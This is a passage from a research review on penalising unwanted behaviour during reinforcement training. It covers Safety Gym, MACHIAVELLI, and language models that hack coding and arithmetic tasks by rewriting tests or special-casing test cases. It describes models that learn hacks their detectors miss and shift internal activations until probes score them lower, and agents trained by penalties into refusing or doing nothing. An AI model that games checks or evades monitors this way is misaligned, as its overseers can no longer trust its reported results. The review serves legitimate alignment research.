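They also argue that explicit limits improve accountability. An auditor can check whether a limit of 1% is met, and raising it to 5% visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

### Safety Gym and the price of staying within the limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching dangerous objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons for using constraints instead of a fixed penalty. A designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety, and a penalty that eventually makes the agent behave safely does not ensure safety while it is still learning.

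The benchmark combines three robots, three tasks and two levels of crowding, which gives 18 constrained environments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set a limit of 25 steps with an unsafe contact. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a self-adjusting penalty, as well as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. They trained every algorithm three times in each environment. The scores are relative to PPO without a penalty, and the last column shows the excess over the limit.

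| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjusting penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with adjusting penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The self-adjusting penalties removed at least about 97% of the excess cost, but the agents also lost at least about 70% of their reward. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the unpenalised agents earned reward by taking unsafe routes. The rest depended on how hard the task was to do safely. With TRPO and the self-adjusting penalty, the simplest robot scored 0.57, while a four-legged robot scored 0.05 because it could learn to walk without constraints but not to walk safely.

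Ray and colleagues included no fixed penalties, so their results show that a self-adjusting penalty can enforce a limit, but not whether it does so better than a well-chosen constant. Their limit of 25 was also fairly loose. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reduced it to 0, the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. The update rule may have contributed, because the average cost can never be below a limit of zero, so λ can rise but never fall. Zero is also the natural limit for reward hacking, which makes this result more relevant than those from the original benchmark.

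### Harmful choices in text games

In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, agents play 134 text games in which harmful acts often help them win. Labels mark each available action for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. Pan and colleagues trained one agent with a penalty. A classifier scores each action, and if the score passes a threshold, the algorithm subtracts a fixed amount from the action's estimated value.

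In 2026, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared this agent with a correction that they applied only when the agent chose an action. They left the trained agent unchanged and mixed its action probabilities with those of a harm classifier:

probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The results below are averages over ten games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the two harm scores are relative to an agent that acts at random.

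| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Correction, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Correction, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their correction outperforms the training penalty on ethical behaviour. The correction does give slightly lower harm scores, but it also loses far more points. The training penalty removed 91% of the violations above the random level and reduced the points by 7%, while the correction with α = 0.5 removed all of them and reduced the points by 47%. With α = 1, the agent's own training no longer affects its choices, and it scores no better than a random player. The correction is more useful against a single harm. When the classifier targeted killing with α = 1, the killing score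 fell to 50, compared with 102 under the training penalty. The correction also needs no retraining, so a developer can change its strength or target at any time.

Suppressing one harm sometimes increased another. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because the games often offer a milder harm as the alternative to a violent one. Penalising only killing can therefore increase deception, much as penalising one version of a hack can make another version more likely.

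Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the correction to favour harmful actions and applied it to the agent trained with the penalty. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the unpenalised agent. This is only weak evidence that the agent had kept its harmful tendencies, because the classifier was itself selecting harmful actions.

### What carries over to language models

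The Lagrangian method isn't specific to robots, and researchers already use it on language models. Safe-RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trains a model on a helpfulness reward while using λ to control its average harmfulness score. *IR³* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for reward hacking, with a ceiling on the part of the reward attributed to hacks. According to the paper, hacking will stay below the ceiling once training converges, but this guarantee can apply only to the method's estimate of hacking.

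Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, prefer a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit. They object that a self-adjusting penalty guarantees safety only on average over training, while the developer deploys only the final model. They prove that their penalty keeps the excess below ε if its weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For rewards between 0 and 3.5 and an ε of 0.01, that means a weight of at least 350, compared with a break-even point of 3.0 in the coding example. In practice they use a moderate weight, which doesn't carry the guarantee. Their position is compatible with that of Ramirez and colleagues, who explicitly exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism.

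Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. This is not clear evidence that the fixed penalty helped, because training also used a new detector of harmful text, which may have mattered more. For example, Safe-RLHF's detector gave a harmfulness score of 0.80 to an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, while the new detector gave it 0.05.

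In experiments with simulated robots, the simulator counts every collision correctly, so the algorithm adjusts λ according to the true number of violations. With a fallible detector, it adjusts λ according to the number of flags instead. The simulated 90% detector wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts, so if the developer limits flagged rollouts to 1%, λ keeps rising even after hacking has stopped. If the model shifts to hacks that the detector misses, flags become rarer and λ falls while the hacking continues.

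Simulated robots also explore differently from language models. The robots in Tessler and colleagues' experiments chose each motor's torque at random around a preferred value, so gentler movements kept appearing in the sample. When a language model samples only hacks, GRPO has no alternative to reinforce, and a self-adjusting penalty keeps rising without changing the policy. The simulated agents were also trained with the penalty, or with a λ rising from zero, from the start, so their results are weak evidence about whether penalties can remove a habit that a model has already learned.

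## Experiments on language models when every instance is detected

For some text tasks, software can identify every unwanted rollout. If a penalty fails on these tasks, missed cases cannot be the reason. In the experiments that follow, penalties usually suppressed the unwanted behaviour, even when they were below the break-even amount. In most of the failures, the model stopped doing anything useful rather than continuing the unwanted behaviour.

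### An arithmetic task with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle from the game Countdown. The model must reach a target number from a few given numbers, using basic arithmetic and each number exactly once. One file states the puzzle and leaves a gap for the answer, and another contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. It earns a reward of 1 if the returned test passes. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle, and count a hack when an answer passes the returned test without solving that puzzle.

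Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement training discovered the hack. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement training, in which the models learned to imitate solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer.

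After imitating these examples, the models still almost never hacked, but several learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had stayed honest when trained by reinforcement alone. It now hacked in 96.3% of its final answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at random in the usual way. Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same few examples, but its hacking rate stayed near zero.

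The proportion of bad examples also matters. In a further test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began latest with the 5% mixture. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with that mixture and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 for every hack. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the larger ones reduced it more. The share of puzzles solved honestly by the model recovered and kept rising throughout training.

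### Why penalties below break-even helped

A hack still earned a reward of 0.25 under the largest penalty, while a failed honest attempt earned nothing. The break-even penalty is 1 on a puzzle the model cannot solve, so all three penalties were too small to make hacking worse than failing.

A smaller penalty may be enough on a puzzle that the model can sometimes solve. If it solves the puzzle with probability q, an honest attempt earns q on average and a hack earns 1 minus the penalty. Honest attempts earn more on average when q is above 75% for a penalty of 0.25, 50% for a penalty of 0.50, and 25% for a penalty of 0.75. The same model solved about 78% of puzzles after imitating only honest examples, so it could become good enough for honest attempts to earn more on average than hacks under all three penalties.

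However, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it can try to solve the puzzle and hack only if it fails. In one transcript Khalifa and colleagues reproduce, the model tries several combinations, finds none that works and then rewrites the test. Under any penalty below 1, this strategy earns the most reward. A model that solved 78% of the puzzles and hacked the rest would have a hack rate of 22%, only slightly above the range the researchers observed. The results are therefore roughly compatible with the break-even condition. The penalties may mainly have removed hacks on puzzles the model could solve.

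GRPO's advantages show how this can happen. The researchers sampled eight rollouts per puzzle. Suppose two solve the puzzle, four hack it and two fail. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the advantages are:

| Penalty | Honest solution | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.25 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| 0.50 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.75 | +1.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
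| 1.00 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces hacks and honest solutions equally. Any penalty favours honest solutions, and in this group a penalty above 0.50 also gives the hacks a negative advantage. But in a group with four hacks, four failures and no honest solution, each hack gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1 under any penalty below 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in the hacks' reward.

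A penalty below break-even therefore works only if the sample contains honest solutions, which were common in this task. It would probably do worse in the coding task with the replaceable test function, where the model initially solves only about 20% of the training problems.

The penalties also began at the first step of reinforcement training, when the model hardly ever hacked, so the experiment did not test whether penalties can suppress hacking that the model has already learned.

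### Prompts, clean data and other benchmarks

Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalties with prompt instructions that forbade changing the test. The instructions reduced hacking faster than the penalties did but damaged performance. The share of puzzles solved honestly settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. The strict instruction would look successful if hack rate were the only measure.

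With inoculation prompting, the developer instead instructs the model to use the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The model hacked almost every puzzle during training and almost none once the instruction was removed. However, its honest solve rate fell early in training and only partly recovered.

Deleting the hacks from the imitation examples worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement training without any penalty, and the honest solve rate was 78%, the highest in the comparison. The developer has to check each example only once, whereas a penalty needs a detector throughout training. Clean examples do not always prevent hacking, though, since two of the eight models learned to hack without imitating any examples.

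The researchers also tested whether the penalties affected behaviour on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. Each problem had up to three visible tests, and the rest were hidden. Here a hack meant passing the visible tests by copying their expected answers or returning a fixed value, rather than by rewriting a test file. The hack rate is the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests.

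On HumanEval, the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% to 38% after reinforcement training without a penalty. As the penalty on the Countdown task increased, the rate fell to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. The penalties had evidently weakened a wider tendency to exploit tests, although the penalised model's rate on HumanEval was still five times the original. These figures are less certain than those for the Countdown task because a language model, GPT-5 nano, identified the hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

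### Penalties and screening in the coding task

The coding task's creators also tested a perfect detector in December 2025, using the exact rule to flag answers that pass only their own tests. They compared a penalty of 3.0 with screening, with three training runs for each method. On test problems, the penalised models hacked about 0% of the time and the screened models 0.9%, compared with 79% for models trained without either.

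The near-zero result fits the theory, which predicts that a break-even penalty, here 3.0, returns the hack to its probability under the reference model.

The researchers expected screening with a perfect detector to prevent all hacking. They attribute the small remaining rise in hacking to correct answers that also replace the test function. The exact rule does not flag these answers, so they kept their full reward and became more common under screening. A model that habitually replaces the test function produces a hack whenever its solution is wrong.

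A penalty discourages replacing the test function because the flagged hacks also replace it. For example, a group of sixteen rollouts might contain three ordinary correct solutions, one correct solution that replaces the test function, eight honest failures and four hacks. With the penalty, each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and every other rollout has −0.58. The five rollouts that replace the test function then have a combined advantage of about −0.58, so on balance training discourages replacing it. With screening, the four hacks are removed, and the only remaining rollout that replaces the test function has an advantage of +1.41, so training encourages replacing it.

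This protection may fail if most of the rollouts that replace the test function are correct, because the penalty may no longer outweigh their reward. To stop the model from replacing the test function at all, a developer would have to flag every replacement, even when the answer is correct.

Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained with the loophole closed. This is surprising, because a perfectly applied penalty of 3.0 gives almost the same rewards as scoring every answer with the real tests. The researchers suggest that models may attempt something like the hack even without a loophole, or that hacking may accompany poor reasoning, but they did not establish the cause. The prompts also differed, since the version without the loophole did not mention the test function. Three runs per method are too few to conclude that penalising hacks improves coding.

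In their later experiments, with ten runs per setting, Wong and colleagues found that models hacked less and coded better when the simulated detectors were more accurate.

### Penalties on individual actions

Li and Shi applied penalties to single actions within a rollout. Before each action, software checks the state of the system against a set of rules. If the action breaks a rule, for example by deleting important files, the penalty applies only to the tokens of that action. The task reward applies to the whole rollout. The method normalises the penalty and the reward separately before combining them.

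The experiment used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by running real commands in isolated computer systems. The rules flagged destructive commands. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B.

| Measure | Task reward and penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

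The penalty reduced violations by 82% without making the agent passive. Li and Shi describe task success as equal because the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. However, both success rates were so low that the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

The experiment is also an easier test than reward hacking, because Li and Shi chose rules that an agent can obey without losing the task reward. If a forbidden action brings no extra reward, the break-even penalty is close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can remove careless or unnecessary harm, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty can remove highly rewarded harm.

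Li and Shi trained a model of about eight billion parameters to repair software bugs that it almost never managed to fix. When they used only the task reward, every rollout in a group scored zero, and the model's behaviour did not change. They then penalised the model for repeating failed commands and editing code without testing it, and gave it credit for running tests and making edits. The penalised behaviours became rarer, and productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other.

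Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this improvement follows directly from the credit, and they consider the fall in penalised behaviours better evidence. Although the model worked in a more disciplined way, it still fixed essentially no bugs in this experiment.

### When doing nothing is safest

An agent that does nothing cannot incur a penalty for a forbidden action. Suppose an attempt takes n steps, each step has a probability e of breaking a rule, and each violation costs λ. The attempt then loses neλ on average. If success earns R and has probability q, attempting the task is worthwhile only when

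qR > neλ

With no task reward, R is zero and any risk of a penalty makes inaction the best choice. This explains why success fell to almost zero when Li and Shi trained their theorem-proving model on a penalty alone. When they added credit for progress, but still no reward for a finished proof, two of three runs collapsed and the other reached perfect success. Three types of reward without a penalty kept the model working in every run.

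A task reward helps, but it has to outweigh the expected penalties. If an attempt takes 20 steps, with a 5% risk of violation at each step and a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the expected penalty is 0.2 in total. With a reward of 1 for success, an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A penalty that suits a capable model can therefore train a weaker one not to attempt the task.

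Rules that do not fit the task can have the same effect. Li and Shi trained an agent on airline customer service with general rules, such as confirming an action before carrying it out. Within a few iterations, the agent avoided violations by not taking the risky actions at all. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this, but average performance was no better than with training on the task reward alone.

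A model can also learn to do nothing even when acting would earn more reward on average. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied training in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and a refusal earns 0. The best policy is to answer only when the probability of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ), which is about 82% when λ = 4.5.

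For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and a 30% chance on the other half. On average, answering an easier question earns 0.45 and answering a harder one loses 2.85. The best policy is to answer the easier half and refuse the rest. But a model that starts by answering everything loses an average of 1.2 per question, so training lowers its general tendency to answer. If the same parameters control this tendency for all questions, the model may start refusing the easier ones too.

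The KL term may not prevent this. If p is the probability of answering, the KL term's effect on the corresponding logit is scaled by p(1 − p), as the reward's is, so it does little to restore answering once answers are rare. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

GRPO adds another distortion once answers are rare. A group of sixteen rollouts may then contain one answer and fifteen refusals, which gives the answer an advantage of +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the size of λ. The threshold for answering therefore moves to 50%, even if the developer intended 82%.

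Che and colleagues found that within ten updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters later began answering again, which is consistent with their theory. Their proof covers a simplified model in which the decision to answer depends on a few shared parameters, and does not fully extend to ordinary language models. The experiments make the problem plausible in practice but do not show how common it is.

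Their remedy is to disallow refusal during training. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and it earns reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence. After training, the developer withholds answers whose stated confidence is too low. In their experiments, this increased accuracy, the reliability of the confidence estimates and the share of questions answered.

### Li and Shi's design rules

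From their experiments, Li and Shi derive four rules for using penalties:

- Penalise specific actions that software can verify, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
- Keep the task reward as the main reason to act, and do not train on a penalty alone.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding acceptable action.
- Make sure that the model sometimes takes the acceptable action, if necessary by adding demonstrations, and choose targets that it cannot game.

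The theorem-proving experiment supports the rule about keeping a task reward, though Che and colleagues' results show that this may not be enough. A comparison on system-administration and customer-service tasks supports including the credits and demonstrations. Only the complete method reliably combined high success with few violations across five runs. Adding a penalty without the credits and demonstrations gave inconsistent results.

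On a chain of file-handling tasks, agents that kept receiving credits after learning the rules produced long, overly cautious episodes. Li and Shi therefore gradually reduced both the penalties and the credits once the model complied.

In a smaller customer-service experiment, exact detection alone did not guarantee success. With a penalty based on exact rules, violations averaged 0.38 per episode, but task success averaged only 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, as one completely successful run and two complete failures would produce. When the model classified its own actions instead, it caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable actions, and none of the runs succeeded.

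### Detecting a hack or repairing the task

Perfect detection isolates the effect of the incentive, but a developer who can detect every hack can often prevent hacking more directly. In the Countdown task, comparing the returned files with the originals reveals any tampering, so the developer could restore the original files before scoring, or make the test file read-only, as Khalifa and colleagues recommend. In the coding task, the exact rule runs the real tests, so the developer could base the reward on those tests instead.

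In both tasks, these repairs give a hack the same reward as a failed honest attempt, as would a perfectly applied break-even penalty. A larger penalty would give a hack less reward than a failed honest attempt. Neither experiment tested a larger penalty, so they don't show whether it would suppress related habits more strongly or cause more inaction.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that a penalty below 1 needs only a detector of tampering, whereas a penalty of 1 amounts to training on the true reward and requires an exact check of every answer. But the file comparison that triggers a penalty of 0.75 could also trigger a penalty of 1 or more, so when detection is this reliable, there is little reason to leave hacking with a net reward.

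The problem is harder to fix when the task reward is correct but the agent reaches the result in an unacceptable way. For example, a company may want an agent to resolve a billing dispute without repeatedly calling someone who has asked it to stop. Better scoring of the final result would not discourage the calls. The company could block them in its own system, but the agent might still make them in a system without the block. A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid the calls, and software can check the call log exactly.

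## Experiments on language models when detection is fallible

Most developers will have to apply penalties with a detector that makes mistakes. In the experiments so far, such penalties worked best when the detector had learned from examples of the same kind of hack, and they often failed when it had not. Training a model against a detector sometimes made the detector worse at recognising hacks, so researchers disagree about whether developers should do this.

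### Three short runs per setting

In December 2025, the creators of the coding task with the replaceable test function tried a penalty of 3.0 with several fallible detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B three times with each detector, for 200 steps per run. The detectors included simulated ones with random errors, a probe and a judge. The probe was trained on answers by models that already exploited this loophole or two similar ones. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model.

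The penalty almost eliminated hacking when the probe was the detector. No run had more than three hacks in 51,200 rollouts, although only 80% of the probe's verdicts during training were correct. Only about half of the judge's verdicts were correct, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on its verdicts also kept hacking low. Models trained with the judge learned less about coding, probably because it penalised so many acceptable answers. Hacking rose above 20% in only one penalised run, which used the simulated 90% detector and a penalty too small to deter hacking on problems the model could not solve.

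Screening did worse, with hacking rising above 20% in four runs, including one with the probe and two with the judge. When a detector flags more rollouts, fewer remain in each update, so the hacks it misses have more influence. In the failed run with the probe, screening eventually removed more than half of the rollouts. However, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones at the same detector accuracy.

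During training, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points in the runs that ended in hacking, and fell slightly or rose in the others. The researchers suspected that some models were learning to escape detection, but too few runs ended in hacking for them to be sure.

### Ten longer runs per setting

In 2026, Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with new detectors, more runs and more steps. This time, most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge penalty solved slightly more test problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer. Both groups did much worse than models trained with the loophole closed.

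| | 2025 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training examples | Hacks from this loophole and two similar ones | General examples of deception |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
| Hacks caught by the judge | 85–95%, during training | 67%, before training |

The penalty probably stopped working mainly because the new probe's training examples included no hacks from the coding task. The probe caught only 51% of those hacks before reinforcement training, which put a penalty of 3.0 well below break-even. The longer training does not explain these failures, because hacking already dominated within the first 200 steps.

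A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained a second probe on answers from three unpenalised runs that had ended in hacking. This probe caught 92% of hacks, and its reported precision implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. They then repeated the three runs from the start with a penalty based on the new probe, and none ended in hacking. The penalty also suppressed hacking in seven other runs that used a different order of training problems.

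According to the paper's appendix, these runs used medium-difficulty problems, some of which were also used to train the probe, so the result may overstate how well the probe works. The untrained model solves 38% of these problems. At that rate, the break-even penalty for this probe is about 2.1, so a penalty of 3.0 was large enough on average.

The change in the judge's results is harder to explain. Qwen3 235B missed a third of hacks before training began, far more than the earlier judge missed during training. But the earlier judge's success may also have been luck. If hacks were rare, its accuracy of about 50% means it wrongly flagged about half of all acceptable answers. With 90% of hacks caught, the break-even penalty on an unsolvable problem would be 7.5, and a longer run might well have ended in hacking.

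The detector used for screening with the exact rule did not change between 2025 and 2026, so the results show how much the number and length of runs can matter. The three runs in 2025 ended with an average of 0.9% hacking. In 2026, four of ten runs ended in hacking, because correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the updates. If each run has a 40% chance of failing, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time, so the 2025 result could have been luck. The extra 200 steps in the 2026 runs may also have contributed to the difference.

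### Random and patterned errors

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well its penalty worked. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the probe and the judge, and the models trained with them learned at least as much coding. If only average error rates mattered, the judge should have done much better than the simulated 70% detector. The judge was 86% accurate before training, and its break-even penalty on a problem that the model cannot solve was 4.70, compared with 7.5 for the 70% detector.

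A simulated detector errs at random, while a real one tends to miss the same forms of a hack repeatedly. Those forms keep their full reward, so training makes them more common and the detection rate falls.

Before training, the judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of other answers. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though they tested only four judges. When judges were allowed to reason before giving a verdict, Qwen3 235B improved and GLM 5.1 got worse.

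For the probe, the researchers could separate two causes of falling detection. A model can produce more of the hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or its internal activations can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To measure the second effect, they ran each answer through both the trained and the untrained model and compared the probe's scores.

In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Its activations changed only after hacking had become common. The change was largest in the layer that the probe read, smaller in a nearby layer and absent in an early one. Some earlier researchers had seen such changes when the detector supplied most of the reward, and others when training optimised directly against the probe. In these runs, an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce them, even though the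 algorithm never received information about how the probe worked.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The researchers also tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the task reward of 3.0. The table shows the average rewards under each penalty with the general deception probe, which catches 51% of hacks and wrongly flags 9.6% of other answers. The averages are based on the model solving 20% of the problems, as it does before training.

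| Penalty | Hack | Average honest attempt | Failed honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.74 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 6.0 | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.08 |

Honest attempts earn more than hacks on average only under the largest penalty, and even then a hack earns more than an honest failure. This fits the results, in which the smallest penalties did not reduce hacking at all, while higher penalties and more sensitive detectors suppressed it better. When penalties were smallest, the models learned to hack despite occasionally being penalised, without first learning to escape detection.

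To compare different settings, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Fewer runs ended in hacking when this ratio was larger (correlation −0.65). A larger ratio also went with a larger shift in the model's activations towards lower probe scores, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). A stronger penalty therefore reduces hacking fairly reliably, but adds some risk of damaging the detector.

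The strongest setting was a graded penalty of 6.0 times the probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. With this setting, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the model gave almost no correct answers. This can happen because a correct solution with a probe score above 0.5 earns less than a useless answer with a score of zero. For example, a correct solution with a score of 0.6 earns 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1, while the useless answer keeps its 0.5 for valid code.

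A graded penalty also gives rollouts different rewards in a group where none succeeds. If most of the honest failures have moderate probe scores, a useless answer with a low probe score gets the highest reward in the group, so GRPO reinforces it. The researchers count these runs as failures of detection too, because the model had learned to avoid the penalty without doing the task. Degeneration was rare, occurring in 12 of 670 runs. Two of those cases came from giving partial credit for tests passed.

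Screening with the probe avoided the change in activations entirely, probably because screening does not push the model away from flagged answers. Some screened runs still ended in hacking, because the probe missed certain hacks from the start and these kept their reward. With judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the detector is a probe, with a threshold low enough to catch most hacks even if it removes many acceptable answers. The low threshold also helps in the coding task because it removes many of the answers that replace the test function without counting as hacks.

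### Easier problems and two other tasks

Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. The easy set cut the share of unpenalised runs ending in hacking from 100% to 60%, and it made hacking less frequent in the penalised runs too. It did more than delay the hack, since hack rates hardly changed when the researchers extended the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps. Even among runs that ended in hacking, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more test problems.

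The researchers applied these lessons together to their medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detection threshold, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of a penalty. The table shows the percentage-point change in the hack rate compared with unpenalised training.

| Task and detector | Simple penalty | Improved design |
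|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced agreement with patients' mistakes to the level of models trained without a reward for agreeing. The judge did not reduce the accuracy of the medical advice, and the probe reduced it by only 1.2 percentage points.

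The improved medical probe was still very inaccurate. It caught 75% of the replies that agreed with a patient's mistake, but it also flagged 48% of the other replies. Screening can still help despite these errors because it lowers the share of replies that agree with a mistake. If half of the replies did so before screening, for example, only about a third of the remaining replies would. However, the model then learns from far fewer good examples.

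The biography probe caught 68% of hallucinated biographies in a test before training, but only about 30% of those the model later produced. The easier examples and screening, which had helped elsewhere, made its results slightly worse. The penalty based on the improved judge worked much better, giving a factual correctness score of 0.32, compared with 0.23 before training and 0.11 after training without a penalty. Training without the doubled reward for detail worked better still, giving a score of 0.49.

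### Strong and weak penalties in another coding task

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, report better results with a detector trained on a large collection of hacks by the same model. They gave Qwen3-8B competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts at each and feedback from visible tests after a failure. In the reinforcement runs, the model could not edit the tests, but it could write a program that recognised the test cases instead of solving the problem. The reward was

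R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the solutions that passed were honest.

The main detector, called the code probe here, reads the activations that the model produces while it writes its answer. The researchers compared it with a question probe, which shows the model the finished files with a question about its truthfulness, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the resulting activations.

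The prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means and explicitly allowed such shortcuts. As a result, about a fifth of its attempts contained a shortcut even before reinforcement training, compared with about 1% under a neutral prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can reduce an already common behaviour. It does not show how well a penalty would work against a hack that the model discovers by itself.

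The table shows the results on new problems during the first 120 steps. Cheating is the share of passing solutions that used a shortcut, and honest passes are a share of all attempts. The "mixed" sets also contain problems whose visible tests expect a wrong answer, so no honest solution can pass.

| Training problems | λ | Code probe: cheating | Code probe: honest passes | Question probe: cheating | Question probe: honest passes |
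|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% | 3.8% | 26.7% |
| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 29.2% |
| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |

Without a penalty, cheating accounted for 82% to 85% of passes in these settings, and only about 8% of attempts passed honestly. The strong penalties more than tripled the honest pass rate, but some of the honest solutions were incorrect. With the strong penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

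The question probe's cheating share at λ = 2 is another reason to distrust small samples. It is 2.8% in an appendix table based on four runs, but 15.5% in the main table, which is based on eight.

The break-even rule accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak penalties. At λ = 1, the code probe gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05, so cheating earned 0.11 on average and failing earned −0.05. With these scores, cheating earns less than failing only if λ exceeds 1 / (0.89 − 0.05), or about 1.2. For the question probe, whose average scores were 0.67 and 0.13, the threshold is about 1.9. A λ of 2 is well above the first threshold but only just above the second.

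### What happened in the longer runs

Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs to 360 steps. At λ = 1, the code probe's penalty became much more effective over time. Over the last 100 steps, cheating made up 0.0% of passing solutions with the code probe and 50.9% with the question probe.

Honest successes may explain this. If an honest attempt on the code probe passes 23% of the time, as the rates above suggest, it earns about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.11 for cheating. On the question probe, an honest attempt earns about 0.09 and cheating about 0.33, so cheating remains the better choice. The evidence is thin, because only four pairs of runs allow a direct comparison and the 95% interval for the difference extends from about 1 to 100 percentage points.

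At λ = 0.5, longer training didn't help. Runs with the code probe reached 95% cheating between steps 140 and 240, compared with 41% for runs with the question probe. The code probe gave cheating a higher score and therefore a larger penalty, so it should have suppressed cheating better. The researchers could not explain why it did worse.

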